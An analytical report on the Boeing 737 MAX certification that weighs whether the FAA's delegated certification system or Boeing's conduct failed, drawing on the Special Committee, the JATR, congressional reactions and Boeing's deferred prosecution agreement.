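# Whether delegated aircraft certification failed as a system or only in Boeing's execution of it

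## How the FAA delegates certification, and what happened with the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States and must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft can enter service there. Federal law lets the agency delegate parts of this work to qualified private people and companies. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a manufacturer's own employees decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether parts of the manufacturer's aircraft meet the safety regulations. Boeing held such an authorization when it developed the 737 MAX, the fourth generation of its short- to medium-range airliner. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

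Official inquiries disagreed about what went wrong in the approval of the 737 MAX. One panel judged delegation sound, while other investigators blamed the FAA's supervision, Boeing's conduct or delegation itself. The disagreement also matters for AI, because developers test their own products and decide on release from the results, and governments have to decide how much to rely on those results.

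### Showing compliance and finding compliance

A new aircraft design needs several approvals before it can enter scheduled service. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the manufacturer's ability to build copies of it, and an airworthiness certificate covers each finished aircraft. The argument about the 737 MAX concerns the type certificate. After the crashes, the US Transportation Secretary appointed five aviation experts to the Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, which examined how the FAA grants type certificates. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) states the principle that the applicant "must show, and the FAA must find" that the product complies.

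The manufacturer applies for certification, shows through analysis, laboratory tests and flight tests that the design complies, and signs a statement that it meets every applicable requirement. Someone with the FAA's authority then checks the evidence and makes a finding of compliance, the formal decision that the design meets a given regulation. Delegation changes only who makes that finding. Boeing would have had to produce the evidence in any case, but under delegation a Boeing engineer acting for the FAA can judge it instead of an FAA engineer.

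Certification typically takes five to eight years, and the MAX took five. The manufacturer briefs the FAA on the design and applies for certification. The FAA sets the certification basis (the regulations the design must meet), and the manufacturer submits certification plans listing the reviews, tests and inspections that will prove compliance. Inspectors check that the parts under test match the drawings, engineers determine whether the design complies, FAA pilots fly the aircraft, and a final board confirms that every item in the plans is complete. For a system such as the flight controls, the evidence includes a system safety assessment, which analyzes how the system can fail, how badly and how often. This analysis relies on assumptions, including how quickly and how well pilots will respond to a failure.

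A manufacturer that changes an existing design can often apply for an amended type certificate instead of a new one. The FAA then reviews only the changes and what they affect. Boeing took this route with the MAX, using the original 737 certificate, which the FAA had issued in 1967 and which Boeing had extended through 13 amendments. As a result, the MAX's certification basis combined regulations from 1967, from 2012, when Boeing applied, and from the years between, along with special conditions and exemptions, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA had convened this panel, known as the JATR, from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

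### From individual designees to delegated companies

Section 44702(d) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code allows the FAA's Administrator to delegate the examination, testing and inspection that a certificate requires, and even the issuing of the certificate, to a qualified private person or an employee whom that person supervises. In aviation law a "person" can be a company. The Administrator may withdraw a delegation at any time and for any reason, and may reopen and reverse a delegate's decision. When Boeing was certifying the MAX, the paragraph did not require the FAA to keep any of this work for itself. Congress added a restriction on delegating work on safety-critical design features in December 2020.

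Delegation is older than the FAA. In 1927 the Commerce Department appointed private medical examiners, and after Congress authorised private help with certification in 1938, the FAA's predecessor began to appoint individual engineers, factory inspectors and pilot examiners as "designees". Many of them worked for the manufacturers whose products they judged. Delegation to companies began in 1956, with a scheme for makers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers that drew on manufacturers' knowledge of their own products. Over the following decades the FAA added schemes for repair stations, airlines and others.

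In 2005 the FAA combined four of these schemes into one, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) gave workload as the main reason. Congress's audit office had estimated in 1993 that certification work had grown fivefold in fifty years, and industry was expanding faster than the agency's resources. The FAA said that delegated organisations already produced approvals as good as its own, and it denied that the new programme amounted to self-certification. Of the 36 parties that commented, 11 supported the proposal in general terms and 14 opposed it, including United Airlines and two unions that represent FAA employees. One objector predicted that a "systems" approach, in which the FAA oversees an organisation and its procedures instead of the technical work of individuals, would weaken technical oversight and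 in time reduce safety. The FAA predicted that it would increase safety by freeing its staff for more critical tasks, and the 737 MAX later became a major test of both predictions.

As FAA policy changed, Boeing moved from individual designees on the 707 in the 1950s to two of the older company-wide delegations on the 777-300ER in the early 2000s. In 2009 it converted those delegations into an ODA, which it used to certify the 787 and the MAX.

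Congress meanwhile pressed for faster certification. The Special Committee maintains that lawmakers explicitly instructed the agency to expand delegation in both the 2012 and 2018 FAA reauthorization acts. That is true of the 2018 act, which required progress towards "full utilization" of delegation. The 2012 act's text on certification was milder. Section 312 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 112–95* (2012) is titled "Aircraft certification process review and reform", and the FAA's *Section 312* implementation plan describes it as a requirement to assess the certification process in consultation with industry. ARSA (2012), a repair-station trade association, summarised it as a call for recommendations to cut costs by streamlining, with a report due in 180 days. An agency that has to streamline with its existing staff will probably delegate more, but this is an inference from incentives,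 and the section does not require it.

The 2018 act became law on 5 October 2018, 19 months after the FAA certified the first MAX model and 24 days before the first crash. It shows what Congress wanted just before the accidents, but it cannot have influenced the certification that preceded them. After the crashes, lawmakers turned from streamlining the process to improving its safety and oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

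### How an ODA works

A company that wants an ODA needs experience, staff and an FAA-approved procedures manual that lists what it may do and how. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization Designation Authorization* distinguishes the company, called the ODA holder, from the ODA unit, an identifiable group of two or more people inside the company who do the delegated work. The FAA's public guide *Delegated Organizations* explains that holders typically perform functions they would otherwise have to ask the FAA to perform.

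Unit members are employees of the company, which selects, pays and manages them. The FAA sets minimum qualifications, including eight years of progressively responsible engineering experience for engineers, and oversees the appointment process, but does not choose the people. Under the older company schemes, the FAA had to approve the individuals. Boeing, Piper Aircraft and the Aerospace Industries Association argued in 2005 that such vetting contradicted the point of overseeing a system. The FAA largely agreed and said it would review a company's selections only until the company had proved that it could choose well. The agency also stated that it does not regard unit members as its own appointees. An individual designee, by contrast, has a personal FAA adviser who observes and rates the work.

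Much of delegation's appeal comes from the FAA's limited staff. When the Special Committee reported, Boeing's unit had 1,399 members, 1,004 in engineering and 395 in manufacturing. The FAA's entire Aircraft Certification Service, which certifies designs from every manufacturer, had about 1,340 staff, while there were some 7,500 private designees across the country. The FAA still tells the public that it lacks the resources to do all the necessary work itself.

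Legally, unit members act independently of their employer while they perform a delegated function. The company must give them enough authority to do the job and ensure that no conflicting duties or "other interference" affect their work. Such interference is usually called undue pressure, and companies run internal channels, including anonymous reporting tools, for members to report it. The Special Committee considered these controls adequate but conceded that commercial priorities can still conflict with a unit's safety priorities. The regulation makes the company responsible for protecting members from interference, though the company is also the most likely source of it. The FAA can inspect for interference but ordinarily depends on the company's own reporting.

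At the start of a project, the FAA decides which certification plans its own staff will handle (retained items) and which the company's unit will handle (delegated items). It weighs how dangerous noncompliance would be, how novel the design is and how far it trusts the applicant. For the MAX, the FAA initially retained 58 of the 93 detailed plans, delegating the other 35, and 67 of the 129 flight test plans. As a project advances and the FAA grows more comfortable with a design, it normally delegates items it first retained, reasoning that its own involvement adds less once it trusts the company's people to determine compliance. It delegated the flight control system, including MCAS, to Boeing's unit in this way after several years of review.

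All these decisions depend on information from the applicant. Information Boeing gave the FAA early in the project helped determine whether an amended certificate would suffice and which plans the agency should retain. Yet no regulation required manufacturers to disclose their design assumptions. According to the Special Committee, the FAA in practice learns of critical assumptions when it reviews the applicant's proposed methods of proving compliance. If an assumption does not come up in that review, or changes afterwards, the process is not guaranteed to catch it.

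The FAA keeps some decisions for itself, however much it trusts its designees. Designees may not approve unproven technologies or departures from FAA policy, grant exemptions, or accept a substitute for a rule as equally safe. They also may not write special conditions, which are rules the FAA issues when existing ones do not fit a novel feature. The FAA's own Aircraft Evaluation Group, which is in a separate branch of the agency from the certification engineers, makes the judgments about pilot training. The ODA regulation does not list these reserved decisions. A commenter asked for a list in 2005, but the FAA refused, saying that its regulations define only what designees may do. It preferred to keep the details in internal orders, which it can revise without the public procedure that a regulation requires.

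A team drawn mainly from the Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office (BASOO), near Seattle, supervised Boeing's ODA. The team carries out a detailed audit every two years, its specialists each review their own field annually, and it examines Boeing's letters announcing new projects to decide what to delegate. Between audits, Boeing must audit its own unit and keep the results for five years. Federal regulations also allow the FAA to inspect the company's facilities and records at any time, and to suspend or end the authorization for any reason. The BASOO also worked on the items the FAA retained, so the engineers who supervised Boeing's delegated work came from the same office that had to examine the most difficult parts of Boeing's designs.

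### The 737 MAX and MCAS

Boeing built the MAX to use engines that burned less fuel than those of the previous 737. The new engines were also heavier, and Boeing mounted them in a new position and lengthened the nose landing gear to keep them clear of the ground. To improve the aircraft's handling, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function in the flight control computer. When a sensor reported a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down and make the control column heavier to pull back. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps up. Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and later adapted it to low speeds too. Christopher Hart, chairman of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, said this changed it from a "relatively benign"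 system to a "much more aggressive" one. When Boeing applied to the FAA, it submitted a list of 12 significant changes. MCAS had no entry of its own and came under "system revisions". The FAA concluded that MCAS required no additional pilot training, and it certified the MAX 8 on 8 March 2017.

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta. According to the FAA's (2020) preliminary summary of its review of the aircraft, MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, and false data from that sensor triggered it. If the pilots corrected with the electric trim switch and then released it, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again after five seconds. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, so repeated commands put the aircraft too far out of balance for the pilots to hold it with the elevator, which the control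 column moves. A cockpit message meant to warn of disagreement between the two sensors worked only on aircraft whose airlines had chosen an optional indicator. Maintenance also contributed. Indonesian investigators found that the Lion Air jet had a replacement sensor with a calibration error from an earlier repair, which nobody had detected when fitting it.

On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring crews to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and the aircraft kept flying. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Three days later, after satellite tracking data and wreckage pointed to a link between the accidents, the FAA grounded the MAX. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing rewrote the software so that MCAS compares both sensors, acts once for each high-angle event and stops while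 the pilots can still control the aircraft. The FAA made all the MCAS compliance findings for this redesign itself and reported spending more than 60,000 staff hours on the review.

### Four questions inside one

Doubts about delegation did not begin with the MAX. At a congressional review in 1973, Representative Jack Brooks complained that "the regulated are regulating themselves". The chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, replied that such safety problems as had come to his agency's attention generally lay in the implementation of delegation and not in the concept. The distinction is useful, but "implementation" has at least two parties to it, the agency that supervises and the company that does the work, and it leaves out the rules that connect them. To ask whether delegated certification failed as a system or only in Boeing's execution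 is therefore to ask four things:

- Is the idea of delegation sound?
- Are the ODA rules well designed?
- Did the FAA run them well?
- Did Boeing act properly under them?

In this report, "system" covers the idea of delegation, the ODA rules and the FAA's management of them, while "execution" covers Boeing's conduct. The idea of delegation would be unsound if company employees could not be trusted to make findings on their employer's products under any workable safeguards, or if the FAA could do the work itself without losing expertise or falling hopelessly behind. Someone can accept delegation but object to the ODA rules, thinking that the FAA should appoint unit members, that an outside body should protect them from pressure, or that items once retained should stay retained. Whether the FAA ran the programme well depends on its staffing, which work it kept, and how hard it examined that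 work. Boeing's conduct concerns what the company told the FAA about MCAS and how it treated the employees who represented the agency.

The remedy depends on what failed. If delegation itself is unsound, that is a reason to bring certification back inside the government. If the rules were bad, that is a reason to rewrite them. If the FAA supervised poorly, it needs more and better engineers, or managers who support the ones it has. If Boeing behaved improperly, penalties and new leadership might be enough, and the rules could stay as they are.

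In practice, these answers are hard to separate, especially those about Boeing's conduct and the design of the rules. If Boeing withheld something the FAA needed to know, that would be a failure of execution. But a process that relies so heavily on what the applicant volunteers, without requiring it to disclose its assumptions, invites that failure, and a critic could fairly say that sound rules would have anticipated it. The diagnoses differ in large part over how much bad behaviour a regulatory system should withstand.

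The inquiries also had different tasks. The Special Committee, which called its approach "collaborative, not investigatory", was to collect information and recommend improvements, not to find fault. It did not evaluate the aircraft technically or test the assumptions behind the aircraft's safety assessments. Its favourable verdict on delegation therefore concerns the process, and rests largely on briefings from people who took part in it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did examine technical documents and spent two weeks on Boeing's compliance records, but its charter concerned the flight control system. Its members did not need to agree on their recommendations, which expressly did not address whether the ODA concept was desirable. The majority on the House transportation committee and the Transportation Department's inspector general worked as investigators and examined what Boeing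 and the FAA had done. A favourable judgment of delegation in principle is therefore compatible with a severe judgment of Boeing. The inquiries do conflict over the ODA rules, in which the Special Committee saw adequate protection for unit members and the House majority saw an inherent conflict of interest.

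## The Special Committee's case that delegation is sound

The Special Committee supported delegation more firmly than any other official inquiry into the 737 MAX. It advised the FAA to keep the current system, which it called "well controlled", and warned that dismantling it could jeopardise the safety gains of recent decades. It also defended how Boeing and the FAA had used the system on the MAX.

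### The panel and its method

Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao created the panel on 25 March 2019, twelve days after the FAA grounded the MAX. She used the 2018 FAA reauthorization act, which also pressed the agency to delegate more. In her letter appointing one of the co-chairs, published by the U.S. Department of Transportation, she asked for a review of the MAX certification from 2012 to 2017, including the use and oversight of Boeing's ODA. She also described the FAA as the global leader in aviation safety for decades, so the panel's instructions already contained a favourable view of the wider system.

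That co-chair was Darren McDew, a retired Air Force general who had run the US Transportation Command. The other was Lee Moak, a former president of the Air Line Pilots Association. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Hylander, Haskins Named to DOT Special Committee* (2019) gives the backgrounds of the rest. Kenneth Hylander was Amtrak's chief safety officer and had held senior safety posts at Delta and Northwest. Gretchen Haskins ran an offshore helicopter safety organisation and had been safety director at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. David Grizzle chaired Republic Airways and had been the FAA's chief counsel. Chao also named a sixth expert, Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineering professor who had directed NASA's Aviation Safety Program, but she did not sign the report. The five signatories had experience inside airlines, the armed forces and regulators, but none of their published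 biographies mentions certifying an aircraft design, so they probably relied heavily on specialists for that.

The panel met those specialists between June and November 2019, and in August it reviewed the MAX programme with FAA and Boeing staff near Seattle. It heard from Boeing, Airbus, four other companies, five trade associations, six unions and employee associations, NASA, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the JATR. The list of presenters includes no relatives of the victims and no union of Boeing engineers, although Boeing drew most of its unit members from its engineering staff. The members thought their collaborative approach encouraged people to speak freely, and they may be right, since engineers who fear blame have reason to say little. But a panel with no mandate to investigate has few ways to check an answer against records that nobody volunteers.

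### The argument for delegation

The Special Committee's first argument was about expertise. Engineers at a manufacturer work with new technology every day, while those who join the FAA from industry can lose touch with it. Experts at manufacturers and at the FAA told the committee that a certification system run entirely by FAA staff would fall behind. Regulators in Canada and the European Union also delegate some certification work.

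This is a good reason to use industry's knowledge, but not necessarily to let industry make the finding of compliance. The manufacturer's engineers already contribute their knowledge when they show that a design complies. Delegation also has the company's staff judge that evidence. The argument is hard to reconcile with the rule that only the FAA may approve unproven technologies, because that rule leaves the newest designs to the FAA staff whom the panel expected to fall behind. If they lack the knowledge to judge these designs, the remedy is to recruit and train better FAA engineers, which the panel also recommended.

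The argument from workload is stronger. Between 2013 and 2017 the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service issued 4,173 supplemental type certificates, which approve modifications to existing designs, 10,340 approvals for new parts and 1,809 mandatory safety directives, while monitoring American-designed aircraft around the world. It had 1,340 staff, compared with 7,500 designees, but many designees also do ordinary work for their employers, so the comparison exaggerates its dependence on outside help. Even if designees spent only a quarter of their time on FAA business, though, replacing them would take nearly 1,900 full-time staff, more than the whole service employed. The panel said that without delegation or significantly more technical resources, the FAA would develop a backlog that delayed industry.

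The second condition matters because Congress decides the FAA's budget. Workload therefore explains why the FAA must delegate a great deal at its present size, but not how much it should delegate or whether it should be larger. The panel conceded that funding might be insufficient but, as Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says* pointed out, did not ask Congress for more.

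Critics had long called delegation "self-certification", a term the Special Committee rejected as inaccurate. It relied on the legal independence of unit members and on the administrator each ODA must have. The administrator needs at least five years' experience working with the FAA on similar projects and must make sure the unit follows its procedures manual. On this view, the government has enlisted additional qualified people to apply its standards and supervises them, so a company that uses an ODA does not approve its own aircraft. The panel added that designees regard their appointment as an honour and guard it closely.

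The panel was right that an ODA differs from a system in which a manufacturer declares its own product safe, because the FAA chooses which findings to delegate and can overrule them. But a person with a legal duty to be independent may still have reasons to fail in it. The administrator must be a full-time employee and, like the unit members, depends on the company for pay and career prospects. The panel's defence also depended on strict oversight, since it said that delegation extends the rigour of the FAA's own process "with strict FAA oversight". If that oversight is weak, most of the objection to self-certification still applies.

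The panel cited the 1973 hearings as historical support. Representative Jack Brooks, who criticised delegation there, also said that such a procedure required "exceptionally critical oversight", a call for supervision rather than abolition. The FAA Administrator replied that Congress had recognised the practical need to use the private sector's technical abilities. The NTSB's chairman blamed the implementation rather than the concept, and Congress left the system unchanged.

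The chairman's evidence is weaker than the panel's use of it suggests. He also said that the problems involved such isolated circumstances that, with one exception, it was difficult to generalise from them, a cautious report that he had found no pattern. He was speaking in 1973, 32 years before the FAA created the ODA, when it still approved the individuals who made findings under the company schemes. The Special Committee itself observed that supervising an organisation takes different skills from supervising a person. His opinion can therefore support the idea of delegation, but it is weak evidence about the rules under which Boeing certified the MAX. And if implementation keeps going wrong, that eventually becomes evidence about the concept, because an arrangement is sound only if ordinary agencies and companies can operate it.

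### What the safety record can show

The Special Committee's last argument was the safety record of US airlines. It reported that deaths fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal year 2019. It credited technology, training, procedures and oversight, among other causes, and concluded that certification had contributed significantly to the safest aviation system in the world.

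Both MAX crashes happened in fiscal year 2019, which ran from October 2018 to September 2019. With about a billion passengers a year, a rate of 0.6 works out at around six deaths, so the figure excludes all 346 people who died on the Lion Air and Ethiopian flights. It covers only US airlines, which is reasonable for judging the safety of air travel in America but a poor choice for judging the FAA's approval of aircraft designs, since most American-designed aircraft are registered abroad, as the panel noted elsewhere in its report.

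The death rate did fall over two decades, but the comparison also overstates the decline because it starts with a very bad year and ends with a very good one. Fiscal year 1996 included the ValuJet and TWA 800 crashes, which together killed 340 people, and was much worse than most years around it.

A more basic difficulty is that airline deaths depend on pilots, maintenance, weather, air traffic control and luck as well as on design, so an airline can have a good record with an unsafe aircraft. American airlines had been flying the MAX 8 with a dangerous flaw, but the panel reported that analysts who searched flight data after the crashes found no case of runaway trim, in which the stabiliser moves without the pilots' command, on any MAX 8 in the US system. A design can be unsafe for some time before a faulty sensor, a particular flight and a particular crew combine to expose the fault.

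The FAA relied on designees throughout the period, and the death rate stayed very low after Boeing and other companies moved to ODAs. This is some evidence against the view that delegation regularly puts dangerous aircraft into service. But a fair test of certification would count accidents worldwide in which a design fault played a part, and would compare designs or systems that company staff approved with those that FAA staff approved. The panel did not attempt such a comparison. Without it, the low death rate is consistent both with good delegated findings and with occasional bad ones that pilots and maintenance crews usually make up for.

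### The verdict on the MAX

The Special Committee concluded that Boeing and the FAA followed the certification process for the MAX and made good-faith efforts to comply with the regulations. It judged that the FAA properly allowed Boeing to apply for an amended type certificate and acted appropriately in deciding which certification plans to retain. The committee listed six things a successful certification needs, including early contact between applicant and regulator, well-understood engineering assumptions and a suitable level of FAA involvement, and found evidence of all six.

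The Special Committee cleared Boeing as well as the delegation system. It located the problem in the technical standards and in the assumptions behind them, some decades old, about how pilots would respond to a failure. Boeing and the FAA had reasoned that if MCAS malfunctioned, the crew would see a runaway stabiliser, for which pilots have training and a checklist. They rated the hazard as less serious than an ordinary runaway stabiliser. The rules did not require anyone to test MCAS for a mechanical failure combined with a human one. Manufacturers also design for an "average pilot", and the committee thought that the average pilot's skills may differ between countries.

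This diagnosis contains the report's best defence of delegation, though the panel did not state it explicitly. If the standards allowed an engineer to assume that pilots would recognise the failure and respond correctly, an FAA engineer applying the same standards could also have approved MCAS. Moving the decision from Boeing's staff to the government's might therefore not have changed the outcome. The remedy would be to change what engineers have to analyse, as many of the panel's recommendations do. The panel called for systematic study of human error in every safety-critical function that a design change affects, multiple-failure tests flown by pilots who resemble the eventual users, and a summary of safety assumptions for airlines.

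The Special Committee's case depends on how much room the standards left for judgment. An engineer had to judge whether the crew would probably cope, and a different engineer might have decided otherwise. The JATR believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The Special Committee could not settle the point because it had not tested the assumptions about pilots. This also makes one of its six favourable findings hard to accept. The committee praised the programme for well-understood assumptions, then said that, with hindsight, several of those about pilots might no longer be accurate.

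Saying that "the process was followed" defends the people involved, who did what the rules required, but it doesn't defend the process. The FAA approved an aircraft in which one faulty sensor could trigger repeated nose-down commands, and if everyone followed the rules in good faith, the rules were not enough to prevent it. The flight tests the panel described are an example. Boeing and the FAA flew the aircraft with MCAS fully working and with it inoperative. Boeing also analysed what would happen if the system activated in error, as it did in both crashes, but the panel mentioned no flight test of that condition.

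The panel also conceded that communication had been fragmented in places, and it asked the FAA and industry to address concerns about undue pressure. Nobody had been required to assess the operational risk of the whole aircraft, and nobody had presented such an assessment to senior managers at the FAA or Boeing. The specialists in the Aircraft Evaluation Group, who judge pilot training, could not be sure of learning about design changes made during certification.

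These weaknesses are in the rules and the FAA's management of them, so "well controlled" is a surprising description. The panel also endorsed earlier recommendations that the FAA strengthen its methods, tools and training for overseeing delegation. Some came from a 2015 inspector general's audit, which found that the agency lacked an effective way to determine how many staff ODA oversight required. A system can be sound in principle even when its supervision needs this much improvement, but its safety then depends on those improvements, and the panel recommended that the FAA keep using the system in the meantime.

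### Would a new type certificate have helped?

Many critics thought that Boeing should not have been able to certify the MAX as a version of an aircraft from 1967. In nearly all its interviews, the Special Committee asked whether a new type certificate would have brought closer scrutiny of the MAX and whether it would have produced a safer aircraft. Every expert answered no to both questions. The committee agreed, finding that certifying an aircraft as a new type and certifying it as a version of an existing one both "result in certification of a safe product".

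The unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems. The witnesses included staff from the FAA, which had approved the amended certificate, and from Boeing, which had requested it. Airbus and other manufacturers have their own interest in the cheaper route of amending a certificate, and Airbus has done so 43 times for its A320 family. The witnesses may have been sincere, but they were answering a hypothetical question, they had mostly worked within the existing system, and the panel reported no analysis of its own to test their answers.

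The reasoning behind the answer is more persuasive than the poll. MCAS was a new function, so the FAA had to consider it under either a new or an amended type certificate. A new certificate would have added a review of parts that had not changed since the 737-800 and had worked well in service. As Aviation Week explained the panel's logic, the mistaken assumptions about pilots came with MCAS and had nothing to do with the aircraft being a derivative. An all-new airliner designed with the same assumptions could have had the same flaw.

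The panel claimed too much when it said that certifying the MAX as a new design would have brought no more rigorous scrutiny. By its own account, a new design must meet all the applicable requirements in force on the date of application. A changed design may keep to older rules for a part that the change affects if the newest rules would add little safety or would be impractical, and the final certification basis of the MAX included such exceptions. A new certificate would have closed that route, although Boeing could still have sought exemptions. It would also have made the FAA review the cockpit as a whole. The panel itself asked for more attention to how new parts interact with old ones and to the cumulative effect of many changes on the crew. A new certificate might still have missed the flaw in MCAS, since it would not have changed the assumption about pilots. The evidence therefore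 supports only the claim that a new certificate would not necessarily have helped.

In its *Response to Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), the FAA gave a different reason for keeping the amended route. New standards can raise costs, which can discourage manufacturers from putting safer equipment into the fleet. The agency said the rule for changed products balances safety against cost, but requires the newest standard, whatever the cost, where a product would be unsafe without it. That requirement depends on somebody recognising that the product would be unsafe, which neither Boeing nor the FAA did with MCAS.

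### Reactions in Congress

Congress divided largely by party over the report. The two leading House Republicans on aviation welcomed it in Air Freight News' *Senators Sam Graves & Garret Graves comment on expert review* (2020), whose headline wrongly calls them senators. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the transportation committee, said an unbiased review had dispelled the claim that the certification system was broken and needed complete rebuilding. Garret Graves, his counterpart on the aviation subcommittee, hoped it would serve as a roadmap for improvements. The panel had concluded that the system was effective, but neither congressman addressed the limits of the panel's mandate.

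Peter DeFazio, the Democrat who chaired the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, was already running his own investigation. In the committee's *Chairs DeFazio, Larsen Release Statements on Newly-Released Report on Certification Process* (2020), he said that 346 people had died "because the system failed" and that it would be irresponsible to leave the ODA system as it was. Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, welcomed the recommendations on staffing and human factors but thought the FAA's process for certifying aircraft needed repair. The report angered relatives of the victims, according to Creedy's *Bouquets and brickbats for Boeing special committee report* (2020).

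The most detailed criticism came from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, in a letter to Chao the day after publication. The committee's *Cantwell to Chao* reproduces it in full. Cantwell praised the panel for recommending that the FAA require manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, formal company-wide procedures for finding and reducing risks, and for urging the agency to build up its workforce. But she thought the report defended a system "in clear need of improvement". She pointed out that the panel's approval of the FAA's level of involvement contradicted the JATR, which had also reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing's unit members. She added that the panel had ignored messages, already disclosed to Congress, in which Boeing employees discussed a motive to minimise the training pilots would need for the MAX's new systems.

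Cantwell had the better case on the facts of the MAX certification. The JATR, one of the bodies that briefed the panel, had examined Boeing's compliance records, and the panel had not. According to Aviation Week, Moak told reporters that his panel had no specific examples of undue pressure, but he acknowledged that it had not had an investigative role. A panel that was not looking for misconduct could easily have missed it. Still, Cantwell's objections do not refute delegation itself, because the FAA could involve its experts closely in safety-critical systems, as she wanted, and continue to delegate routine work.

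The two Graveses kept defending the process. In a statement carried by AJOT, they said the inspector general's timeline of the MAX's certification showed that the FAA had followed its process, relying on assumptions that the agency and Boeing now had to re-evaluate. When the transportation committee's Democratic majority issued a report on the MAX, the two men objected that other inquiries had not called for wholesale reform of certification, according to BloombergQuint's *Lawmakers Rip Boeing and FAA for Roles in Flawed Max*. Yet on 28 September 2020 both joined DeFazio and Larsen in introducing a certification bill. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's summary of the bill, *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act* (2020), lists among its aims restoring certification authorities that the FAA had "ceded to industry over time".

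## The case that Boeing withheld what the FAA needed to know

In January 2021, a year after the Special Committee credited Boeing with good-faith efforts to follow the rules, the company accepted responsibility for deceiving the FAA. It signed a *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Justice Department, which charged it with conspiracy to defraud the United States but suspended the case for three years, provided Boeing met certain conditions.

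The agreement is the best evidence that the failure was in Boeing's execution rather than in the system. Nobody who certifies an airliner can repeat all of the manufacturer's work, so both government engineers and company delegates depend on the manufacturer to describe the design truthfully. If it misdescribes a flight-control system, certification can fail even with good rules and competent supervisors.

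### What Boeing admitted

The deception concerned pilot training. The Aircraft Evaluation Group compares a new version of an aircraft with the previous one and sets the extra training pilots need, on a scale from Level A to Level E. Level B generally meant a few hours on a computer or tablet, and Level D generally meant time in a full-flight simulator. The group also publishes a report on the aircraft, and the manufacturer must copy relevant information from it into the manuals and training material for US airlines.

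Boeing designed the MAX to need no more than Level B training, so that airlines already flying the 737 could switch cheaply. It made a small team of technical pilots responsible for telling the Aircraft Evaluation Group what the group needed to know. In June 2015 the team's chief and other employees told the group that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed wind-up turn, a tight corkscrew manoeuvre that airliners do not normally fly with passengers on board. This was true of the original design. Boeing then extended the system's range from roughly Mach 0.6–0.8 down to Mach 0.2, so that it covered nearly all the speeds at which the aircraft flies, including those around take-off and landing. Boeing told FAA staff who worked on airworthiness about the change, but not the Aircraft Evaluation Group. On 16 August 2016 the group provisionally chose Level B, on the assumption that Boeing would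 make no significant changes to the aircraft's systems.

According to the statement of facts attached to the agreement, the chief technical pilot discovered the change on 15 November 2016, when MCAS activated at low speed while he was flying a simulator. He told a fellow technical pilot in a chat message that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it was not a lie, because nobody had told them about the change. Both men knew that the provisional training decision rested partly on the old description, and that they were responsible for correcting that description.

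They did not correct it. When an FAA employee asked the chief technical pilot about the simulator session, he did not mention the change. A week after the session, Boeing returned a draft of the group's report and proposed deleting a reference to MCAS, on the grounds that the system operated outside normal flying conditions. The chief technical pilot repeated the request in January 2017, and the group agreed. Its report of 5 July 2017 required only Level B training. Neither the report nor the manuals and training material that airlines received mentioned MCAS. After the Lion Air crash, the second pilot, by then the chief, misled the FAA about how much he had known.

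The two pilots kept MCAS out of the group's report, but the idea of leaving it out was older, since their November proposal referred to an existing agreement with the FAA. AirInsight, an aviation analysis site, quotes an official finding that Boeing asked the FAA, within hours of the redesign's approval, to remove MCAS from the flight crew's operating manual, and that the FAA agreed. If the technical pilots learned of the redesign only in November, that earlier request may have been honest. Boeing would still be at fault, because its engineers would have failed to tell the colleagues who described MCAS to the FAA that they had made it much more active.

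### How far up the company it went

Justice Department prosecutors wrote that the misconduct at Boeing was not pervasive, that it involved few employees and that senior management had not helped carry it out. They gave this as one reason for not appointing an independent monitor. They also noted in Boeing's favour that other employees had told different FAA staff about MCAS's wider operating range.

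In calculating the fine, however, prosecutors raised Boeing's culpability score by two points because someone among its "substantial authority personnel" had taken part in the offence, condoned it or deliberately ignored it. This is consistent with what they wrote about senior management, because under federal sentencing rules the term covers supervisors and others with real discretion as well as executives. The chief technical pilot could therefore have qualified.

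Boeing and the prosecutors negotiated this account, and both had reasons to keep it narrow. A company would rather blame two technical pilots than its executives, and prosecutors prefer facts they can prove from messages. The agreement is therefore better evidence that the deception took place than that it was limited to the two pilots. Part of the dispute continues in civil court, where subsidiaries of Norwegian Air accuse Boeing of duping them into buying the MAX. They have asked a judge to order a former executive to testify about what top leaders heard during the plane's development, according to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*.

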